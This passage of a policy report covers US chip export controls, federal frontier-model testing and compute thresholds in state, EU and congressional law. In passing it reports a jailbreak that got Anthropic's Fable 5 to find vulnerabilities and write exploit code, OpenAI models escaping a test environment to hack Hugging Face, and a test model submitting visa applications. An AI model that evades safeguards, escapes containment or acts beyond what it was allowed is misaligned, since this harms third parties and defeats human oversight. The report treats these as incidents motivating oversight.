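The government also has to want to tighten the controls. The tariff gives officials a reason to let the sales continue, since a 25 percent charge on $2.4 billion of chips would raise $600 million in a single quarter. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published by The Information, cites three people who said Kessler had pushed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster. If that is true, case-by-case review was less careful than the rule implies.

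### Did rivalry with China protect the controls?

A common explanation for the controls' survival is that many politicians in both parties want to stay ahead of China. Compute reporting was meant to protect the public from dangers that might never occur, and few voters would have noticed its repeal. Chip controls target a named rival with a large army. A president who abolished them would have to explain, including to members of their own party, why Chinese weapons designers should have better computers.

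Several members of Congress have defended the controls as a way to stay ahead of China, a goal people can support without believing that advanced AI is dangerous in itself. At a hearing in January 2026, Mast warned that China would probably overtake America in an "AI arms race" if it could buy Nvidia's chips freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). In April 2026, Crawford and Mast credited the controls with strengthening the American lead in the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026). McGuire (2025) told a House subcommittee that the controls were among the most powerful tools available in the competition with China.

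The events of spring 2025 fit the explanation. The administration restricted the H20 in April. In May it dropped the diffusion rule, including the limits on Poland and India, but it kept limits on China and issued new guidance on Chinese chips and on AI training for Chinese companies. Kharon, a company that analyses sanctions risks, described this as taking "narrower aim" at China.

Rivalry with China does not reliably keep controls strict, since the administration approved nearly 900,000 H200 chips for Chinese companies. Defenders of that decision also appealed to rivalry. Kessler said in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, endorsed a post arguing that a bill to restrict such sales would weaken Trump's position against China, ArcaMax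 reports. On this view, America wins by keeping Chinese developers dependent on its chips. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the chips is evidence against this strategy. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) reports that Sacks himself said China was "rejecting" the H200.

Rivalry helps to keep the controls in place, but it also gives a president a reason to trade them away, because China dislikes them and he can offer to relax them in negotiations. Trump agreed to H200 sales after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce, BIS began a one-year suspension of its rule on affiliates of listed companies.

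Congressional support for the controls did not prevent the sales. In January 2026, Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) described Republicans who were uneasy in private but mostly supported the president in public. Less than two weeks later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill to restrict chip exports, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). BIS kept approving licences that spring.

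The scandal over Huang's reported affair with an alleged Chinese spy then made the subject harder to ignore. Within about a week of Huang's resignation in November, BIS issued its long-planned rule on data centres and Mast published the licence figures. The timing suggests that rivalry with China restrains a president most when a scandal draws attention to particular sales.

Rivalry with China therefore probably made the controls too politically difficult to repeal, but it left the administration free to decide how many chips to sell. Support based on rivalry is also hard to transfer to safety rules for American developers, because someone who wants to beat China may favour keeping chips from Tencent and still oppose reporting duties that might slow an American lab.

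## The return of federal oversight of frontier models in 2026

For more than a year after ending the reporting duty on American developers, the Trump administration did not replace it with anything comparable. It changed course in spring 2026 in response to a specific danger. In April, Anthropic decided that an early version of its Mythos model was too dangerous for the public, and let only the government and a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and technology companies test it. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Mythos reportedly found flaws in widely used software that people had missed for decades. By the end of June, the government had taken several steps, none of which used a compute threshold. It had signed testing agreements with three more developers, issued an executive order on frontier models (the most capable models of the day) and sent Anthropic a directive that led it to shut down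 two models worldwide.

### The institute that survived

In late 2023, within days of Order 14110, the Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Revoking the order did not abolish the institute, because the order had not created it. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and kept it running.

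The agreements with developers were probably the most valuable thing CAISI inherited. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Tom's Hardware concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part, but Meta was not among the five companies.

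CAISI's testing can reveal more than a questionnaire. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the underlying model can do. Officials from other agencies can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings. Under Order 14110, BIS would have received the results of the companies' own red-team tests, whereas CAISI can run its own. But the companies take part voluntarily, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not require anyone to publish the results.

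The Commerce Department later removed the page that announced the new agreements, which leaves even less of the arrangement on the public record. The removal does not mean the testing stopped. CAISI tested Anthropic's safeguards that June, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, referred to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models.

CAISI survived the change of president far better than compute reporting did. It kept its relationships with developers and now works with more companies than it did under Biden, partly because it could change its purpose without changing much of its work. An administration needs to know what models can do whether it is worried about foreign hackers or about losing control of the models.

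### Executive Order 14409

Trump nearly signed a more demanding order in May. The draft asked developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before wider release, according to Tom's Hardware. Several companies had planned to send executives to a signing event on 21 May, but Trump cancelled it because he disliked the text. He told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, Newsday reported. On 2 June, without a ceremony, he signed a version that cut the access period to 30 days.

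Order 14409, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a process that would work as follows:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, develop a classified test of how good AI models are at advanced cyber tasks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
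2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies. The director of the NSA decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They might include operators of power grids or banks, who could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems.

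Developers can decline any of these steps, and the order rules out reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The 30 days come before the limited release to partners, so the public may have to wait longer, although many summaries describe the period as a review before public release. Thirty days is the maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government two days.

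The order identifies models by what they can do, which avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold. It would cover a small model that is very good at hacking and exclude a huge one that is bad at it. The NSA can also update the test without a new order. But nobody can test a model's hacking skills before it is trained, whereas a lab can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10^26 operations. Labs also cannot easily check their models against a classified threshold, although the government may share its assessments. Order 14110's definition covered both cyber and biological dangers. The new test covers only cyber abilities, so it would miss a model that is mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

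Ropes & Gray (2026) describe putting an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial AI as a significant choice. It was also abrupt, because four weeks earlier Commerce had described CAISI as the industry's main point of contact for testing. Yet the order does not list NIST among the bodies the NSA must consult before designating a model.

The framework was due by 1 August. On 9 September, a group of advocacy organisations asked Trump to publish it because the process was still confidential (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The order came with no new money.

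Companies may still have good reasons to take part. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. But the next president can revoke Order 14409 as easily as Trump revoked Order 14110.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners working on cyber defence. The American government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

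Researchers at Amazon then found a way around them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had a series of tense calls with senior officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. A White House official told Politico, as quoted by IAPP, that export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us."

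Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter barred the company from giving foreign nationals access to either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. According to HSF Kramer, the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

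Anthropic disputed that the danger justified the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It later tested several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching this conclusion, but it named the models, so the government could have checked the results. According to Cyber Security News (2026), NSA reviewers as well as Amazon executives had raised concerns. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI.

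The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, after 18 days, Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

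Besides the filter, the dispute led Anthropic to promise designated agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance national-security capabilities, quick notice of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting around a model's safeguards), and computing power for the government's own tests. These commitments go further than Order 14409, but they cover only one company and depend on it keeping its word.

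### Was the directive lawful?

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, in which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. Such letters are fairly routine in the chip trade, and BIS sent one to Nvidia in 2025. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the power was not new, but using it against every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

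Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises two main doubts. The first is that the letter does not match the regulation it cited. That regulation deals with military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China and Russia, so it does not cover an ordinary civilian in Canada. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology, which fits better but does not resolve the second doubt.

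Using a model over the internet may not be an export at all. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released" to them. Fable's users send questions and get answers, but they never see the model's weights or code. BIS had classified cloud computing, which works in much the same way, as a service outside export controls. Its rules on releases within the United States also exclude object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

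The government could reply that access lets rivals copy a model by "distillation", asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often complained of Chinese labs doing this. The reply is plausible, but it would justify restricting almost any good model and has little to do with the jailbreak that prompted the letter. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out a simpler defence, that officials who fear foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities should stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. That is sensible in an emergency, but it assumes that the law allows them to do so.

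A court may never rule on the controls. Anthropic complied and negotiated. Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff had lost access, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty.

### A broader control than the one BIS disowned

The diffusion rule's control on model weights, category 4E091, was still in the regulations in June 2026, although BIS had promised not to enforce it. The directive was much harsher in most respects.

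| | Category 4E091 | June 2026 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models above 10^26 operations, with exceptions | Two named models |
| Foreign users on the internet | Free to use them | Barred without a licence |
| Companies based in allied countries | Could receive the weights | Barred without a licence |
| Notice | Published rule, four months to comply | Private letter, 90 minutes to comply |
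| Time in operation | Never enforced | 18 days |

Harvard Law Review suggests that Commerce might in principle have had a stronger legal basis if it had listed the models under a category such as 4E091. This would probably not have helped much, because the category was aimed at theft and left foreigners free to use American models over the internet. That use was what worried officials in June, and the directive was a response to misuse.

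The directive also had a weakness that a general rule would have avoided. The Cato Institute objected that other labs offered models with advanced cyber abilities, and that like cases should be treated alike. This unequal treatment was a practical problem as well as a legal one, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have switched to GPT-5.5 if it could find the same vulnerabilities.

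### Can the government improvise in a crisis?

The June events offer an argument against standing rules such as compute reporting. The government had no licensing system for models and no reporting requirement for companies, yet it used a 2018 law to stop a model three days after release. BIS had needed 88 days to send its first compute survey. If officials can act this fast once they see a danger, they arguably have little reason to burden companies beforehand.

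Other companies seem to have noticed. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the path in Order 14409, according to S&P Global (2026). HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and offer it first to a small group of approved organisations, although no rule entitled the government to ask for this.

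But acting fast requires knowing what to act on, and here the government's position was much weaker.

| Task | Without compute reporting, in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Test an unreleased model | Possible if the developer offers it |
| Delay a release | Possible by asking, with export controls as a threat |
| Cut off foreign users of a released model | Possible within hours, on doubtful legal authority |
| Learn of a training run in progress | Only if the developer mentions it |
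| Locate the large clusters in the United States | No regular reports |
| Find a developer who has not volunteered | Depends on intelligence, the press or a tip |

The June case was easy in several ways. The government knew Anthropic, which had shown it the model in advance. Another company found the flaw and reported it. The model ran on servers where Anthropic could switch it off, and Anthropic chose to comply. If a developer had published the weights instead, the government could not have recalled the copies. The R Street Institute similarly argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, and that software has few.

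Export controls would be even less useful against a model that a company kept to itself. The directive restricted foreigners, so a lab could have kept using a dangerous model internally as long as only American staff used it. The government might not know that the model existed. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward. Kessler responded by talking about limiting the spread of models, which helps only with models the government knows about.

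Compute reporting would not have caught the Fable jailbreak either. Officials would have known about the training run, but the flaw came to light only after release. So the episode is not much of an argument for compute reporting, nor is it much of one against it, because the insurance argument is mainly about dangers that nobody has yet reported to the government.

The government drew on an export law that Congress had passed eight years earlier and a testing institute that Commerce had set up in 2023. Without people who already knew how to test Anthropic's safeguards, officials would have found it harder to judge when the models could safely return.

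Because the government improvised, customers around the world also lost a product without warning, and some must have wondered whether to depend on American models again. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, called the removal arbitrary and abrupt in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) and thought it undermined the government's programme to promote AI exports. BIS had dropped the diffusion rule partly to spare companies burdens and uncertainty. Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

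### The Super Intelligence Force

The administration's next steps were again voluntary. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment at the White House to independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as continuing a system of self-regulation. Trump called the commitment "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

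On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The last two subjects go beyond Order 14409, which dealt only with cyber abilities.

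The task force also plans a reporting system for AI labs, meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, will build it. The task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes its leaders warning companies that "delayed notification" would not be tolerated. But the task force's first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that did not report a problem.

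This system could fill part of the gap that left the government depending on a report from Amazon in June. It would not replace the compute reporting requirement that Trump revoked in January 2025, because companies would report only incidents. A lab could still build a cluster and complete a very large training run without telling the government, provided nothing went noticeably wrong. The 120 days end on 12 February 2027, and the task force may recommend something broader by then.

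## Compute thresholds in statute: California, New York, the EU and Congress

No federal rule has required American developers to report their training compute since January 2025. But the European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of 10^25 operations, and laws in California and New York use 10^26, the figure from Executive Order 14110. A president cannot cancel any of these laws by executive order. However, statutory thresholds can be slow to change, while developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same compute.

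### What California requires

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and might miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill with the same compute threshold.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. A company that has trained or started training such a model is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

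Since 1 January 2026, every frontier developer has had to:

- publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, covering basics such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them
- report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger.

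A large frontier developer must also:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report on each model, including how far outside evaluators took part
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The state's attorney general can sue a large frontier developer for up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with billions in revenue.

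California uses training compute to decide which companies and models the law covers, but it does not collect the figure, and developers do not have to state it in any of these documents. Anyone outside the company must estimate a model's training compute to tell whether it should have had a report.

The best-known test of the law came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold. This is not very surprising, because most kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. One kind covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and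 happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments had narrowed some categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of Californian and European incident rules that found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that were each too small to report. The missing duty matters for insurance, because near misses are some of the best evidence about dangers that have not arrived yet.

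OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November the state announced its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act and the European AI Act

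Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act has the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. Penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

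The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more compute than that is presumed to pose "systemic risk". The EU count is also broader than the one in California's law, because it includes compute used to generate synthetic training data. The Act has no revenue test. A company can argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does.

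The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. It must evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. It must also keep technical documentation, including the amount of training compute, and provide it to the AI Office on request.

These duties began on 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market at that date. The Commission has had enforcement powers, including the power to impose fines, only since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, that would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation.

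Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that had no frontier developer by California's threshold of 10^26 operations. They found that only the EU puts a binding duty on developers to evaluate their models. On public estimates, no company based in any of the twenty had trained a model above that threshold by the end of July 2026, so France's Mistral, for example, would not be a frontier developer under California's law.

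The four regimes collect rather different things.

| | Order 14110 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold (operations) | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^25 |
| Test of company size | None | Some duties only above $500 million in revenue | Above $500 million in revenue | None |
| Notice of planned training runs | To Commerce | None | None | To the Commission, once the company knows the model will cross the threshold |
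| Register of large clusters | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety incidents | No separate duty | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Duties began | January 2024 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

The European law comes closest to replacing the training-run reports that Trump ended. An American lab that plans a run of more than 10^25 operations, for a model it will sell in Europe, has to notify the European Commission of the run but not its own government. None of the statutes replaces the register of clusters.

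In other ways, the American state laws go further than the 2023 order. They make companies publish their safety plans, whereas answers to the federal survey are confidential. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the aim as generating evidence about risks to improve later policies. This is reasonable, but it depends on companies disclosing what they find, and California has no inspectors who can visit a data centre.

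### Attempts to override the state laws

The first serious attempt to block state AI laws came before Newsom signed SB 53. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money and considered shortening it to five years. Many Republican governors objected, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. That autumn House leaders tried and failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defence act.

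Trump then tried to act without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it found most burdensome, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He could make those laws expensive for states to keep, but only a court or Congress could override them. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

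In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, and Colorado replaced the law the following month. Federal pressure can therefore work, though that law covered decisions on matters like jobs and loans and had no compute threshold. SB 53 has held up better. An article in the National Law Review lists its main duties as in effect, and Ziosi reports that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

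In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a federal law that would override many state AI laws. Such a law is the most serious threat to SB 53, which does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting system that is at least as strict as its own, which would avoid duplication if Congress passed a strong national law. But Congress could also override SB 53 with a weak law, or with one that imposes no safety duties.

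### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In Europe, the legislature that passed the AI Act also weakened part of it. The European Commission proposed an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before many of the Act's duties were due to begin. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published that month by the National Law Review, gives the new dates for what the Act calls high-risk AI systems:

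| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The postponement concerns particular uses of AI, such as a bank's credit-scoring system. The duties for developers of general-purpose models had started a year earlier, and the Omnibus did not change them. It did not raise the threshold of 10^25 operations or delay the Commission's power to fine developers. It also banned AI apps that create fake nude images of people, effective December 2026.

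The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to law, so a statute is not safe from a legislature that wants to change it. Schwab and colleagues discuss researcher Anton Leicht's argument that repeated delays have weakened the Act and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. He has a point about the delays, but they have mostly affected other parts of the Act. His claim about enforcement is harder to assess until the Commission tries to fine a large American developer.

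### Frontier models below the threshold

A law can also fail without being repealed or postponed, if the models it was meant to cover no longer meet its definitions. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer published evidence that this has begun to happen (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). He wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that some of these models had advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and said public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

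SB 53 counts compute used for reinforcement learning, so it matters whether that figure includes it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that it does. In a reply to the post, the commentator Vladimir Nesov says some of Anthropic's Opus models are probably below California's threshold, while its larger Fable and Mythos models may well be above it. Nesov had earlier guessed that one generation of Opus took 3 × 10^26 operations. If it took fewer than 10^26, a well-informed outsider overestimated by a factor of more than three and put the model on the wrong side of the threshold.

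Suppose a company with several billion dollars in revenue trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations in total. The company's duties depend on what other models it has trained.

| Duty | If it has also trained a model above 10^26 | If it has not |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53: report on this model at release | No | No |
| SB 53: safety framework | Yes, but it need not cover this model | No |
| SB 53: summaries of risks from internal use | Only for its larger models | No |
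| SB 53: report incidents involving this model | Encouraged, not required | No |
| SB 53: protect employees who report dangers | Yes, including dangers from this model | No |
| EU: notify the Commission, evaluate the model and report incidents | Yes | Yes |

The first column probably describes Anthropic, since Kaplan's statement covers most of the company's models but not all. Anthropic would remain a large frontier developer, with a published framework and a channel for reporting incidents to the state. The law's protection for employees is wider than its other provisions because it covers dangers from the company's general-purpose models of any size. An employee who reported a serious danger from the smaller model would therefore be protected, even though the company would not have to report an incident involving it.

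The second column is more worrying because a company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations does not count as a frontier developer, no matter how capable its models are or how much money it makes. New York's law uses the same two thresholds, so it will have much the same gap when it takes effect.

Later training can bring a model back under the law. If the company continued training the same model with another 3 × 10^25 operations, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26, and the company would have to publish a report when it released the new version. If it trained a new model from scratch, the count would start from zero.

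A developer could also train a very large model for internal use and train a smaller one for release on its answers. SB 53's rules for counting the smaller model's compute do not mention the compute behind the larger one. The original RAISE bill, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, dealt with this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million.

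The European threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, works much better. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations is at eight times the limit, and even the broader range of models that Kaplan describes would be covered unless they used fewer than 10^25. Below that limit, developers of general-purpose models must still meet basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, and the Commission can designate a particularly capable model as a systemic risk.

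Order 14110 would have missed the model too, because it had the same threshold as SB 53. But it would still have required the company to report its cluster if the cluster was large enough. A cluster at the order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed, could complete the training run in 23 days. The government would have known that the company could train such a model, even without a report on the model itself. A register of clusters is therefore less vulnerable to better algorithms than a threshold for each training run.

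backslashN calls the news really bad for international agreements that rely on verifying compute, because developers could train dangerous models on clusters too small for anybody to monitor. Nesov is less pessimistic. If the first Fable 5 model needed 3 × 10^26 operations, and methods have since become about three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 to match it today, and more to match its successors. These figures are guesses, but the reasoning is sound. A fixed threshold may still catch the most capable models of the day for some time, while missing models that match those of a year or two earlier. Whether this is good enough depends on when models become dangerous. If last year's best models were already dangerous, a threshold that catches only this year's is too high.

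### Who can change the number

The California legislature foresaw some of this, writing in SB 53 that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state might then need further legislation. It also told the California Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the three under review: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify that. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, less than a month after Kaplan's article.

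But the department can only recommend changes. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition, but amendments replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, according to the Assembly's analysis. The legislature now has to pass a new law to change the threshold. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. Under Order 14110, the Commerce Department could have changed the US threshold by itself. California's arrangement prevents an official from weakening the threshold alone, but it also prevents officials from fixing it without the legislature.

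The simplest fix would be to lower the threshold to the European level of 10^25 operations. Anthropic's draft federal bill would do this, and David Sacks objected in October 2026 that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him asking whether 10^25 operations is still the frontier. The question is fair, because a well-funded startup can afford a training run of that size. An H100 running at 40 percent of its theoretical speed would need about seven million hours, which would cost about $14 million if the chip rents for $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $140 million.

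A revenue test addresses much of the objection because it can exempt startups from the more expensive duties. But it also exempts small companies with dangerous models, which a compute threshold was supposed to cover. No single number can cover every dangerous model and exclude every harmless startup, and the tradeoff gets worse as algorithms improve.

Some developers are considering a different measure for limits they would set themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. The labs would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models. A better algorithm lowers the loss even if compute stays the same, so this measure would not go out of date as the 10^26 threshold has. But Kaplan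 points out that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A regulator would also have to rely on the developer to report the loss honestly, whereas it can at least count the chips in a data centre.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has not enacted a compute threshold for AI developers or restored the reporting duty that Trump ended. As of 4 December 2026, it was considering three major proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would stay in force under any of them.

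The revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others. It would also let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

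These bills rely mainly on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones, not on registering training runs and clusters. The SAFE AI Act would probably come closest to restoring what the government lost in 2025, since evaluators inside a company should hear about a large training run while it is under way, and might learn more than BIS would have from a questionnaire. Under the MONITOR Act, a developer could finish training a model and use it internally before having to ask for approval to release it, so the government would get little of the warning that Order 14110 was meant to provide.

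The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would go much further by outlawing superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026). The government could hardly enforce a pause without knowing where the large clusters are and what they are being used for, so it would also need something like the old reporting system.

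Other bills deal with chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to include location verification, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that chips had been diverted. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use American chips over the internet. Neither bill appears to have become law, so BIS issued its November rule on data centres without clear authority from Congress over remote access. The bills would help the government track American chips and their users abroad, but would not give it information about what American developers are training at home.

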